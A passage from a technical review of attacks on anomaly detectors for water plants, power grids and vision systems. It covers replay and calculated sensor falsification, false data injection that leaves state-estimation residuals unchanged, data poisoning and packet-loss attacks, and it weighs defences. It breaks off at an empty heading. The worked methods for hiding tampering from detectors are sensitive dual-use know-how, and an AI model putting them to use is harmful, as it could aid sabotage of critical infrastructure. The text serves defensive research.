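The white-box attacker starts with the true readings and finds the one the detector reproduces worst. The attacker then tries other values from that sensor's normal range, keeps the value that lowers the total error most, and moves on to the next sensor. The search ends when the error falls below the threshold or after a set number of attempts. The black-box attacker passes the abnormal readings through an autoencoder trained on recorded traffic. The table gives the detector's recall, so lower numbers are better for the attacker.

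| Sensors controlled | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| WADI, all 82 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| BATADAL, one controller's | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, one controller's | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

When the attacker controlled every sensor, replay matched or beat both alternatives. It also needed no computation, whereas the white-box search averaged 2.28 seconds per row on BATADAL and 0.60 seconds on WADI. The WADI average is below the one second between readings, but the time varied enough that some searches probably took more than a second.

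The result shows that knowing the detector adds almost nothing once the attacker can replace every reading with a genuine old one. This knowledge is not a disadvantage, because a white-box attacker who controls every sensor could also replay old readings and would do just as well. The 0.14 on BATADAL reflects the limits of one search method, which gives up after a certain number of attempts, and Erba and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks are not necessarily optimal.

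The researchers also tried the white-box and black-box attacks on the WADI testbed while it was running, with control of all the sensors the detector used. They tampered with the plant's pumps and valves in five ways. The detector caught four of the five without concealment, but none when either attack was used to hide the tampering.

### Controlling only some sensors

Replay became much less reliable when the attacker could falsify only some of the readings. Erba and colleagues repeated the test with smaller and smaller sets of sensors, again measuring recall.

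| Sensors controlled | Replay | White-box |
|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, 35 of 43 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| BATADAL, 25 of 43 | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| BATADAL, 10 of 43 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| WADI, 70 of 82 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| WADI, 30 of 82 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| WADI, 10 of 82 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| WADI, 4 of 82 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

Replaying the readings of 25 BATADAL sensors made the attack easier to detect. The detector caught 94% of the attack readings, compared with 60% when the attacker falsified nothing. Two other types of neural-network detector gave similar results on BATADAL. Replay evaded them only when the attacker controlled at least 40 of the 43 sensors.

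A partial replay mixes readings from two moments. Suppose a detector receives four readings, each on a scale from 0 to 1: whether a pump is on, the flow through it, the pressure at its outlet and the level of the tank it fills. In normal operation, the pump, flow and pressure readings are all 1 or all 0, and the level is never below 0.4. If the pump, flow and pressure readings disagree, a simple autoencoder trained on this data might replace each of them with the average of the three. It might also replace any level below 0.4 with 0.4. The alarm threshold is 0.005. An attacker has switched off the pump and let the tank drain to 0.2.

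| Falsified readings | Pump | Flow | Pressure | Level | Error | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.010 | Yes |
| All four, replayed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | No |
| Flow and level, replayed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.167 | Yes |
| Level, raised slightly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | No |

Replaying the flow and level readings makes the error about 17 times as large as leaving all the readings unchanged, because water now seems to flow through a pump that is off. The level reading no longer reveals the attack, but the flow reading does. An attacker who knows the detector can calculate that only the level reading needs to change, and that 0.3 is high enough. A saboteur might guess this with four sensors, but a good guess is much less likely with 82 sensors and a network that has learned how they vary together.

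Replay attacks can lower recall even when the attacker controls less than 95% of the readings. Erba and colleagues conclude that such attacks fail below that level, which describes the BATADAL results for the sets of sensors they chose but is too strong as a general rule. On WADI, replaying 70 sensors (85%) lowered recall from 0.68 to 0.55, and replaying four lowered it to 0.44. On BATADAL, replaying only one controller's sensors lowered recall from 0.60 to 0.36, nearly as far as the white-box attack did.

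The choice of sensors probably made replay look less effective than it could be. For each set size, Erba and colleagues gave the replay attacker the sensors that the white-box attack had changed most often. Those sensors suit a calculated attack, but they may be a poor choice for replay if they leave out closely related ones. Sensors on one controller usually belong to the same part of the process, so replaying them together preserves many of the relationships between them. That could explain why replay worked well with one BATADAL controller, although the same approach hardly worked on WADI.

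### Trading access for knowledge

Wide access and knowledge of the model can therefore substitute for each other. An attacker who controls every sensor does not need to know how the detector works, while one who knows the detector can hide most of an attack by falsifying four of 82 sensors. Both attackers falsify sensor readings, so the experiments compare crude falsification with calculated falsification and do not test an attacker who alters the detector itself.

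Other work suggests that knowledge of the detector becomes valuable when attackers have limited access. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) cites an earlier study in which attackers with access to a SWaT detector's gradients hid real attacks by falsifying an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors.

*Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* also compared ways of choosing false values for one or two of the hydraulic system's 17 data channels. The attacker's aim was to make the model that judges the condition of parts such as the cooler and the pump rate a worn part as healthier than it was, without setting off the detector's alarm. Random changes set off the alarm in 95.9% of cases, and changes calculated to mislead the condition model without regard to the detector set it off in 97.9%. Changes in the direction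 that the detector responded to least set it off in only 36.5%, but they did little harm. Changes that took both models into account set off the alarm in 49.2% of cases and caused more than twice as many falsely reassuring results as those that took only the detector into account. These figures are medians over five ways of dividing the data.

So knowing the target model helped the attacker little without also knowing the detector that protects it. The random changes were a weak attack, though, because they rescaled and shifted a channel without regard to what normal readings look like. A replayed recording of the same channel might have set off fewer alarms.

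An attacker who knows neither the model nor most of the sensors may still succeed by keeping the false values small. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) points out that a large neural network can reproduce slightly false readings almost as well as true ones, so the reconstruction error stays low. USAD, a detector that relies on this error, can miss attacks that stay within two standard deviations of normal data. Such small false values can cause damage only where the plant has little safety margin, such as in a tank whose pump stops just before the water reaches the rim.

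Recorded data can also replace some knowledge of the detector. The black-box attack of Erba and colleagues did about as well as the white-box attack with one BATADAL controller. With all the sensors but only a random 5% of the recorded data for training, it still reduced recall to 0.22, compared with 0.14 with all the data. The same trained autoencoder also worked against two detectors of different designs. On WADI, however, the black-box attack did much worse than the white-box attack, so how well recordings can replace knowledge of the detector depends on the plant.

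A second detector can catch false readings designed to evade the first. Anand and colleagues simulated an attack on a power grid in which the attacker knew exactly how the operator's main detector worked and designed false readings to stay below its threshold. The attacker didn't know that the operator also ran TimesFM, a general forecasting model from Google that had never been trained on data from the grid. Large differences between TimesFM's forecasts and the false readings reliably revealed the attack. Anand and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about TimesFM, who might have been able to evade both detectors.

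### Flipped labels beside calculated readings

Moradpoor, Abah and colleagues (2025) compared label flipping with adversarial examples on the same data in *Adversarial Attacks on Supervised Energy-Based Anomaly Detection in Clean Water Systems*. Their plant is a computer simulation of chlorination that uses hot water in place of chlorine. They trained detectors on 96,000 labelled records and tested them on 24,000, about half of them normal and half from attacks. Each record contained the temperature, tank level, cold-water flow and voltage of the cold-water pump.

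They flipped training labels either at random or on the records farthest from the model's boundary between normal and attack. The second method, called targeted flipping, requires a model to locate that boundary. To make adversarial examples, they left the training data unchanged and altered the test records with the fast gradient sign method or the saliency-map attack.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack record higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

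| Detector | No attack | Random flips | Targeted flips | Saliency map | Fast gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.49 | 0.655 | 0.7025 | 0.4225 |
| Support vector machine | 0.802 | 0.4925 | 0.6525 | – | – |
| Neural network | 0.99 | – | – | 0.72 | 0.7425 |

Only logistic regression faced all four attacks. The fast gradient method did the most damage to it, closely followed by random flips, and the saliency map did the least. An attacker who knows nothing about the model seems to do nearly as well with random flips as one who can calculate its gradients.

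The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. Moradpoor and colleagues flipped between 0% and 70% of the labels, in steps of ten percentage points, but don't state which share produced the AUC figures. Random flipping does little harm as long as most similar records keep the right label, and here it reduced performance only when it affected more than half of the labels. A saboteur could probably change far fewer. Ozbek and colleagues seriously damaged several SWaT detectors by contaminating just 1% of the training data.

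The fast gradient method was also allowed large changes. It moved each measurement by 5% to 30% of its full range. At 30%, a half-full tank would appear to be 80% or 20% full, which an operator might well notice. The AUC also counts normal records that look like attacks after the change, which do not help a saboteur hide an event.

The paper contradicts itself on whether random or targeted label flipping does more harm. Its discussion of the individual models concludes that random flips are worse because they increase missed attacks more, but its comparison of the models and its conclusion call targeted flips more effective. Both could be true, depending on the share of labels flipped. Targeted flipping began to reduce performance before it reached half of the labels, so it is probably worse at low shares, while random flips may do more damage at very high ones.

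Some of the counts are doubtful too. Moradpoor and colleagues report that, after random flipping, logistic regression missed 11,993 attacks and caught none. But the test set contains 12,007 attack records and 11,993 normal ones, so they may have confused the two classes. The study shows that both routes can ruin a simple detector, but it does not show which route needs less access.

### Changing when messages arrive

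An attacker can also mislead a detector without changing any values. Many network intrusion detectors divide traffic into short time windows and calculate statistics for each one, such as the number of packets and the average gap between them. Ennaji and colleagues studied an intruder who changes when they send their own packets so that some fall into a different window.

With two-second windows, for example, a packet sent 3.9 seconds after the start would fall into the window from 2 to 4 seconds. A delay of slightly more than 0.1 seconds moves it into the next window, which changes both windows' statistics without changing the packet's contents. The attacker shifts a packet only if the necessary change is within the normal variation of that traffic stream and below a fixed limit. The attacker doesn't need to query the detector or use a substitute model, but has to guess how long the windows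 are and when they start.

Ennaji and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of classifier with 14 types of malicious traffic from two datasets. With a limit of one second, the share of windows it hid ranged from none to almost all. In one dataset, the attack hid 41% of the ransomware windows that a neural network had caught, but only about 6% of those that two tree-based classifiers had caught. It hid less than 2% of the denial-of-service, scanning and password-guessing windows. In the other dataset, it hid 85–96% of the windows from a distributed denial-of-service attack. The distributed attack sent so little traffic that moving a few packets could leave a window empty. An empty window produces no record to classify, and Ennaji and colleagues counted it as a success for the attacker, which partly explains the high figure.

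Larger shifts were more effective but easier to detect. On one type of traffic, a check that compares packets with their expected timing missed 92% of the altered traffic when shifts were limited to 0.1 seconds and 34% when they were limited to one second.

An attack that repeatedly queried the detector was considerably more successful on the same type of traffic. It needed 29,120 queries, which an operator who logs queries would almost certainly notice. It was also allowed to change the statistics directly, sometimes to combinations that real traffic couldn't produce, so its success rate would probably be lower on a real network. The timing attack is a data-level attack that is somewhat less effective but requires much less of the attacker.

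Shifting packets hides less than a replay attack, however. The classifiers in these tests are meant to detect malicious network traffic, not abnormal water levels or flows. An intruder may get past them this way, but if they then make a tank overflow, a separate detector that monitors the sensor values will still receive the true readings.

### When the controllers and the records disagree

A replay attacker who controls every reading that reaches SCADA may still not control every reading in the plant, because controllers also exchange values with one another, and most of these never reach the supervisory records. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* that more than 95% of the messages carrying sensor values or the states of pumps and valves in SWaT stay at the control level.

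An attacker can replay normal values to the supervisory system while the controllers work with manipulated ones. A detector that relies on the supervisory records then has no direct evidence of the manipulation, however well it was trained.

Sheng and colleagues built a program that extracts the control-level values from copies of the network traffic. This is difficult because a message may pack many values into a long string of unlabeled bytes, in a plant-specific layout. In messages between one SWaT controller and the others, the program recovered 12 of the 13 values that two experts had identified. It missed the state of one valve, which never changed during the recording.

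They then gave the recovered values to two existing detectors, PASAD and GeCo, and tested them on attacks in which the supervisory records looked normal. When the attacker falsified a sensor value, adding the recovered values to the supervisory records raised PASAD's F1-score from 0.15 to 0.93 and cut its average time to raise an alarm from about 187 seconds to 4. GeCo's F1-score rose from 0.78 to 0.88.

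Sheng and colleagues raised the scores further by comparing the two levels directly. They kept every alarm in which the detector had high confidence, but kept the others only if the supervisory and control-level values disagreed. PASAD's score rose to 0.99 and GeCo's to 1.00. When the attacker falsified the state of a pump or valve instead, PASAD scored 0.99 and GeCo 0.97.

These results depend on attacks that Sheng and colleagues built by combining recordings of normal operation with values from real SWaT attacks, because the published attack data lacks matching traffic and records. The program also needs unencrypted messages that repeat regularly in a fixed layout.

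Erba and colleagues gave their strongest attacker control over every reading that the detector received, and replay then worked almost perfectly. If the operator adds control-level values to the detector's input, the same attacker controls only part of that input, and the replayed readings conflict with the rest as they do in a partial replay. An attacker who tampers with the sensor itself avoids this conflict, because the controller receives the false value and passes it on to SCADA.

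## False measurements in power grids

The power on each line of a grid depends on the voltages at its two ends, so engineers can write most of the relationships between readings as equations. A detector in a water plant has to learn such relationships from recordings. Control centres use the grid equations to find faulty meters without machine learning. An attacker who knows the equations can falsify a group of readings so that they still agree with one another.

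### Estimating the state of the grid

A control centre receives noisy meter readings from across the grid and uses state estimation to find the voltages that best fit them. The state is the size and phase angle of the voltage at each bus, a point where lines, generators or customers connect. The phase angle is how far the alternating voltage at a bus runs ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference bus, and power flows along a line from the end whose voltage is ahead. Operators use the estimate to decide how much each power station should produce and to judge whether the grid could survive the loss of a line.

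In the simplest model, the readings depend on the state through

$$z = Hx + e$$

where $z$ contains the $m$ readings, $x$ the $n$ unknown state values and $e$ the meters' random noise. The matrix $H$ gives the response of each reading to each state value. There are more readings than unknowns, so the estimator chooses the state that leaves the smallest weighted squared error:

$$\hat{x} = (H^\top W H)^{-1} H^\top W z$$

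The weights in $W$ are larger for more accurate meters. The residual, $r = z - H\hat{x}$, is the difference between the readings and the values calculated from the estimated state. The usual test for bad data adds up the squared residuals, each divided by its meter's noise variance. It raises an alarm if the total, $J$, exceeds a limit that ordinary noise would exceed only rarely, such as 5% of the time.

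Suppose two identical lines run side by side and the state is the power through each. Two meters measure one of the lines, and a third measures the total through both, so $H = (1, 1, 2)$. With a true state of 10 and no noise, the readings are 10, 10 and 20. If the meters are equally accurate, the estimate is $(z_1 + z_2 + 2z_3)/6$.

| Added to the readings | Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Size of residual |
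|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 10, 20 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4 on the third meter | 10, 10, 24 | 11.33 | −1.33, −1.33, 1.33 | 2.31 |
| 2 on the first, 4 on the third | 12, 10, 24 | 11.67 | 0.33, −1.67, 0.67 | 1.83 |
| 2, 2 and 4 | 12, 12, 24 | 12 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

If each meter's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, falsifying the third meter alone gives $J = 2.31^2/0.25 = 21.3$, far above the 5% limit of 5.99 for three readings and one unknown. Changing all three readings in the right proportions moves the estimate further and leaves no residual.

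### Why the test misses the injection

The last row of the table is an example of a general attack. The attacker chooses an error $c$ to introduce into the state and adds $a = Hc$ to the readings. The new estimate is

$$\hat{x}_a = (H^\top W H)^{-1} H^\top W (z + Hc) = \hat{x} + c$$

because $(H^\top W H)^{-1} H^\top W H$ is the identity matrix. The new residual is then

$$r_a = z + Hc - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x} = r$$

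The false readings look exactly like genuine readings from a grid in the state $x + c$. Real noise makes the residual nonzero, but the attack doesn't change it. Tightening the limit would cause more false alarms without making this attack any easier to detect.

The attack can hide a real danger or make a false one appear. Suppose each line in the example can safely carry 11 but is carrying 12. Subtracting 2, 2 and 4 from the measurements lowers the estimate to 10 and hides the overload. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) credits Liu, Ning and Reiter with formalising this attack.

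### What the attacker has to know

To calculate $Hc$, the attacker needs to know how the lines connect, their electrical properties and what each meter measures. These are facts about the grid, not a trained model, so this is a data-level attack. The attacker also needs write access to every meter whose reading must change to produce the chosen error. An attacker who controls all the meters could skip the calculation and replay an old set of readings, which would pass the residual test if the grid's layout had not changed.

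An attacker who gets $H$ slightly wrong is more likely to be caught but can still escape detection. An attacker who thought that all three meters in the example responded equally would add 2 to each. This moves the estimate to 11.33, as falsifying the third meter alone did, but $J$ is only 5.3 before noise. With noise, the test would catch this attempt about half the time, compared with about 99% for the single falsified meter.

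Hoque and colleagues simulated a standard 14-bus test grid and varied how much of the injection the attacker could make consistent. Attackers with partial knowledge were the easiest to detect, because they made large changes that were inconsistent with each other. The residual fell to the level of ordinary noise only when the attacker had full knowledge.

An attacker can replace some of this knowledge with recordings. An eavesdropper on the two lines might record 8, 8 and 16, then 10, 10 and 20, then 13, 13 and 26. The third reading is always twice each of the others, so the eavesdropper can construct the attack without seeing a diagram of the grid. In a larger grid under the linear model, principal component analysis can recover these proportions from enough past readings.

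*Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who uses past data to find errors in the state that barely change the meter readings. Suppose two readings depend on two state values as $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 + 1.01x_2$. Raising $x_1$ by 1 and lowering $x_2$ by 1 leaves the first reading unchanged and lowers the second by only 0.01, which is easy to hide in noise. But ordinary noise would also cause large errors of this kind, so a careful operator should already regard the estimates of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as unreliable.

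### The full alternating-current model

The linear model, known as the DC model, assumes that voltages are all the same size and that flows are proportional to differences in angle. Real transmission grids use alternating current (AC), for which the active power entering the grid at bus $i$ is

$$P_i = V_i \sum_k V_k \left(G_{ik}\cos\theta_{ik} + B_{ik}\sin\theta_{ik}\right)$$

where $V$ is the size of a voltage, $\theta_{ik}$ the difference in angle between two buses, and $G$ and $B$ describe the lines. A similar equation gives reactive power, which moves back and forth without doing useful work. The readings become $z = h(x) + e$, with a curved function $h$ in place of the matrix $H$.

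An attack designed for the linear model doesn't quite fit the AC model. Suppose the angle across a line without losses is 10°, and the attacker wants it to look like 14°. Using the linear model, the attacker would raise the active-power reading by 40%, close to the correct 39%. But the linear model leaves out reactive power, so the attacker doesn't change that reading, although it should nearly double. Whether the operator's test detects the mismatch depends on its size relative to the meters' noise. In the 14-bus tests by Hoque and colleagues, the AC test stopped flagging attacks designed on the linear model only when the attacker's knowledge of the layout approached 50–100%.

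An attacker with the full model can calculate an exact injection, $a = h(x + c) - h(x)$. Hoque and colleagues used it to shift one angle by 4° in the 14-bus grid. The average $J$ was 43.6 with or without the attack, and the bad-data tests raised no alarms. The result was the same in a 118-bus grid. Unlike $Hc$, this injection depends on the grid's current state, so the attacker has to know or estimate that state.

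Past readings can also be enough for an attack on the full AC model. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) trained an autoencoder on 1,440 past sets of readings, without giving it the lines' electrical properties. An ordinary autoencoder may reproduce normal readings perfectly and still turn a changed state into physically impossible readings, so they built the general form of the AC equations into the network and left it to learn the values for the particular grid.

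Tests of the attack used six simulated grids with 14 to 200 buses. With the standard size of false change, 95.1% of the altered readings passed the residual test, which was set to pass 95% of genuine ones. The pass rate was 97.0% for changes a tenth as large and 92.4% for changes three times as large. A learned detector that also relied on reconstruction error did slightly worse than the residual test. The attack was less successful with fewer recordings, and its pass rate dropped sharply once the attacker controlled too few meters.

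### Adding a learned detector

A learned detector can look for combinations of readings that are physically consistent but rare in normal operation. What it can detect depends on the data it receives. When Hoque and colleagues trained a classifier on residuals alone, it caught 99% of careless changes but only 7% of injections of the form $Hc$, close to its false-alarm rate of 6%. A better classifier using only residuals would not help, because these injections do not change the residual.

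Detection based on network traffic has similar limits. Hoque and colleagues used traffic from real and virtual substations to test a detector whose input was only the structure and timing of messages. It detected 98% of the time windows in which an attacker blocked reports and 87% of those with replayed messages. When the attacker changed the reported values directly, it detected only 11%, because its input did not include those values.

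A detector that receives the actual readings makes the attack harder, because the false readings must satisfy the equations, look normal to the detector and still cause the intended error. *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids* (Sánchez Collado, 2026) adds that they must comply with the communication protocol.

These requirements can conflict even in the two-line example. Suppose a neural network flags the readings 12, 12 and 24 because the lines rarely carry that much power. A gradient method might change them to 11, 13 and 23, which may fool the network, but $J$ rises to 9.3 and the residual test raises an alarm. The attacker could instead send 11, 11 and 22, which look more normal and leave no residual but halve the intended error. An attacker has more options in a larger grid, where changing the apparent state of other buses may disguise a false value at one bus.

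Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, argue that standard adversarial perturbations fail for this reason. They apply the fast gradient sign method to images and to a detector of false grid measurements. Its success rate on images rises quickly while the pictures still look almost unchanged. On the grid, stronger perturbations steadily increase the residual, which crosses the alarm limit before many of the attacks get past the learned detector.

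Modified attacks work better. The report describes a version of the Carlini–Wagner method that starts with an injection that already passes the residual test, then searches for a change that lets it evade the detector too. The change of attack intensity measures how much of the original attack remains, and a value near one means nearly all of it does. Attacks that evade the detector more often generally score lower, so part of their success comes from doing less harm.

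In *Pseudo-Feature Padding*, Riya, Hoque and colleagues (2026) tested a constrained attacker with full knowledge of the detector. They simulated grids with 14, 30, 118 and 300 buses using the linear model and made each adversarial example satisfy its equations. An ordinary neural network caught only 30–40% of the examples, while one that had also trained on adversarial examples caught 59–64%. The technical report's argument therefore applies to perturbations that ignore the grid's physics, but not to every attack that uses gradients.

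Adding random extra inputs to the network raised detection to 92–96% against an attacker who did not know about them. Adding zeros instead did almost as well, at 93–95%, so most of the benefit probably came from the attacker not knowing about the change rather than from randomness. Riya and colleagues left attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

An attacker who can see the detector's scores doesn't need its gradients. Hoque and colleagues generated random variations of $c$, kept the one that their random forest detector scored as most normal, and repeated this for eight generations. Every candidate attack had the form $Hc$, so none could trigger the linear residual test. The detector's macro-F1, the average of the F1-scores for normal and attacked readings, fell from 0.97 to 0.33.

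That test apparently set no minimum size for $c$, so some of the successful attacks may have been nearly harmless. In a stricter version with some lines unmetered, the attacker had to keep a fixed error in the target state. The detector then caught only 26% of attacks. Training the detector on similar attacks raised this to 53% but slightly reduced its performance on ordinary data.

A substitute model was less useful to attackers than access to the real detector. On recordings from a different test grid, random changes lowered the forest detector's macro-F1 from 0.96 to 0.79, changes calculated on a substitute neural network lowered it to 0.80, and changes made by an attacker who could query the forest itself lowered it to 0.67. Hoque and colleagues let these attackers edit the detector's inputs without checking whether a real grid could produce such values, so the results can be used to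 compare types of attacker knowledge but not to estimate the damage to a real grid.

### Generated attacks

Attackers can also train a generative model on past data and use its output as false readings. *GenAI-FDIA* (Razzaque and Hira, 2026) tested twenty such models against the residual test and a learned detector that looks for unusual sequences. The table gives the share of attacks that got past each detector.

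| Simulated grid | Past the residual test | Past the learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| 14 buses, linear | 86.6–100% | 0–7.4% |
| 30 buses, linear | 1.6–100% | 0% |
| 14 buses, AC | 100% | 23.6–93.5% |

On the linear grids, passing the residual test did little to help an attacker if the operator also had the learned detector. On the AC grid, false readings from the best generators passed both checks almost as often as normal readings would. Razzaque and Hira used about 35,000 samples for the AC grid and 2,000 for each of the others, which may explain some of the difference.

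The low figures for the 30-bus grid came from a mistake in how some attack generators applied the physical equations. These generators corrected the rescaled readings and then converted them back into physical units, which broke the proportions again. Making the final correction in physical units raised their pass rate to 100%. This correction uses the complete matrix $H$, so the attacker needs the same knowledge as for the original injection. On the AC grid, a correction based on the linear model made the attacks easier for the learned detector to catch.

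The experiment doesn't show clearly whether knowing more about the grid helps a generator. According to the paper's abstract, limiting the attacker's knowledge makes attacks less stealthy. But in the experiment, generated readings became less realistic as the generator received more of $H$, and one measure of their difference from real readings rose almost fiftyfold on the 30-bus grid.

### Readings with too little noise

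False readings generated by a neural network may be detectable because they are too consistent. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, studied three attacks that replace the real readings with a neural network's output. The network is trained to minimise its average squared error, and because it can't predict each meter's random noise, its error is lowest when it leaves most of the noise out. The false readings therefore fit the grid's equations better than genuine ones do.

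The usual residual test can't detect false readings that have too little noise, because it raises an alarm only when the residual statistic $J$ is too high. In a simulated 14-bus AC grid, the median $J$ was 40.2 for normal readings and between 1.9 and 10.0 for the attacks. In a 118-bus grid, it was 354.7 for normal readings and between 8.0 and 16.0 for the attacks. The lack of noise is easier to spot with more meters, because hundreds of meters are very unlikely to all be accurate at once.

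Liu and colleagues therefore added a lower limit, so that unusually small values of $J$ also raised an alarm.

| Simulated AC grid | Caught by the usual test | Caught with upper and lower limits | False alarms with both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 buses | 1–5% | 89–93% | 4.0% |
| 118 buses | 2–5% | 99% | 4.1% |

The new test needs no examples of attacks and almost no extra computation. Three standard outlier detectors, which are more elaborate and received all the residuals, caught at most 6% of the attacks. They looked for readings far from normal, and the false readings were closer to the centre than genuine ones. Stopping the generator's training early didn't help the attacker. Whenever the usual test caught no more than 6% of attacks, the test with both limits still caught at least 73%.

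Detection fell to between 70% and 88% when the meters' noise did not follow the usual bell curve or when errors in different meters were related. Liu and colleagues did not test attackers who knew about the lower limit. Such attackers could presumably add random noise of the right size to their readings.

The lower limit also doesn't catch every physically consistent attack. An attacker who adds $Hc$ to the real readings keeps their noise, so $J$ stays the same. Xiao and Weng's method also adds a calculated difference to the real readings, and would probably avoid the limit for the same reason. Replayed readings contain real noise too. The limit therefore helps mainly against attackers who invent a complete set of readings and leave out the noise.

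### Introducing the error slowly

Even a perfect injection changes the estimated state, so an operator can compare that state with its recent history. Hoque and colleagues tested two ways to do this. The first predicts the next value of an angle from its recent trend and adds up the prediction errors. The second uses principal component analysis to learn which combinations of voltages occur in normal operation, then measures how far the current estimate is from them.

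They introduced exact AC injections at different speeds, with 50 trials at each speed. The table gives the share that each test caught.

| Change in the angle per step | 14 buses, trend | 14 buses, combinations | 118 buses, trend | 118 buses, combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

A slow attack evades the trend test because the prediction gradually adapts to the false values. Comparing combinations of values works better because an angle that is wrong by half a degree is equally unusual whether the error built up over a minute or a day. But each run in the 118-bus grid lasted only 40 steps, so the slowest attacks could have moved the angle by at most 0.8°. The attacks that went undetected had not yet had much effect, and more of them might have been detected in a longer run.

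An attacker who falsifies values at several buses together could imitate a normal combination and evade the second test, but this would limit the errors they could choose. In the 14-bus grid, an average of 88% of the squared size of an error in a single angle or voltage was outside the normal combinations. To evade the test, the attacker would have to spread the false change over other buses and might no longer get the error they wanted.

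### Misleading a load forecast

Operators also must predict how much electricity customers will use, because some power stations take hours to start. An attacker can change the weather or demand data used in the forecast, or corrupt the past records used to train the forecasting model. Zografopoulos and colleagues say attacks on forecasting could lead to incorrect generation schedules and reserves, but they don't estimate the size of these effects.

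The harm depends on more than the forecast error. In an invented example, a model predicts demand of 1,000 megawatts (MW) at 25°C and 20 MW more for each extra degree. The weather service expects 33°C, so the correct forecast is 1,160 MW. An attacker who lowers the temperature in the data feed by 3°C reduces the forecast to 1,100 MW, an error of about 5%.

If the operator has 100 MW in reserve, it can cover the 60 MW shortfall without cutting anyone off, but running expensive reserve plant for two hours at an extra \$150 per megawatt-hour costs \$18,000. If the reserve is only 50 MW, the operator has to cut off 10 MW of demand. Raising the temperature reading by 3°C instead causes an equally large forecast error, but leaves 60 MW of unneeded capacity. Keeping that capacity ready for the same two hours at \$20 per megawatt-hour costs \$2,400. Zografopoulos and colleagues make a similar point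 about electricity prices: failing to predict a shortage can leave too little reserve, whereas overestimating ordinary prices mainly leads to wasteful scheduling.

Poisoning the records could make the error harder to notice. If an attacker lowers the recorded demand on hot days until the model learns that demand rises by 12 MW per degree, the forecast is 8 MW too low at 26°C but 64 MW too low at 33°C. A test on mild days would show only a small error, and the full error would appear when the grid had the least capacity to spare.

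Neither attack in the example requires a copy of the model, since it's common knowledge that hot weather increases the use of air conditioning. A copy would help the attacker find the smallest change that exhausts the reserve, or spread the change over several inputs to make it less obvious. The operator can check a forecast against actual demand within a day, but may have no such check for an error in the estimated state. An attacker who wants to cause a shortage through the forecast may therefore get only one good attempt before the operator investigates.

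## Degraded and spoofed inputs to vision and driving systems

An attacker who wants a vision system to miss a road sign can damage the image on its way to the model without calculating anything, whereas false readings in a power grid have to fit the grid's equations. In *KISS*, Chuprov, Reznik and Zatsarenko (2025) tested both this approach and adversarial examples. They concluded that attacks on the communication network can cause substantial harm with little knowledge of the model, while adversarial attacks need strong distortions. Their results show that network attacks can be very damaging, but not that they do more damage than adversarial attacks.

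### Losing packets on the way to the model

Networks send an image as a series of packets. Video systems often use UDP, a protocol that doesn't resend lost packets. An attacker who floods the network with traffic can make it drop some of the image's packets, and the receiver has to rebuild the image without them. Even a low loss rate can affect nearly every image. If an image takes 150 packets and the network loses 2% of packets at random, the image loses three on average and has only about a 5% chance of arriving intact.

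Chuprov and colleagues trained the object detector YOLOv3 on clean images of road signs, then tested it on images that had lost packets on a real wireless network. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when the detector misses signs or reports ones that aren't there. They tested adversarial attacks on Google Vision and Amazon Rekognition, commercial services whose models they could not inspect. They tuned the attacks on open models, then submitted 101 altered images of stop signs. The table includes only the strongest of the four attacks.

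| Attack | Model | Signs | Before | After | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% packet loss | YOLOv3 | Traffic signs | 70.69 | 27.78 | 61% |
| 5% packet loss | YOLOv3 | Traffic signs | 70.69 | 10.14 | 86% |
| 2% packet loss | YOLOv3 | Stop signs | 84.46 | 41.38 | 51% |
| 5% packet loss | YOLOv3 | Stop signs | 84.46 | 30.77 | 64% |
| Adversarial | Google Vision | Stop signs | 99% | 20.8% | 79% |
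| Adversarial | Rekognition | Stop signs | 67.3% | 31.7% | 53% |

The figures for YOLOv3 are average precision, while those for the two services are the share of images in which they found the sign. For stop signs, the only category in both tests, the adversarial attack lowered the scores about as much as packet loss did. The tests also used different models. YOLOv3 had trained only on clean images, a practice that earlier research had linked to poor performance under packet loss, and nobody tested the commercial services with missing packets.

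Some distortions improved detection. Adding random noise to the stop-sign images raised YOLOv3's average precision from 84.46 to 99.32, and turning them grey raised it to 99.03. Chuprov and colleagues suggest that these changes remove unimportant details. The score on the original images may instead have been unusually low, which would make the other stop-sign comparisons unreliable too. The same changes lowered the score for traffic signs. One of the weaker adversarial attacks also raised Rekognition's detection rate, from 67.3% to 71.3%.

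### Flooding and noise on the same model

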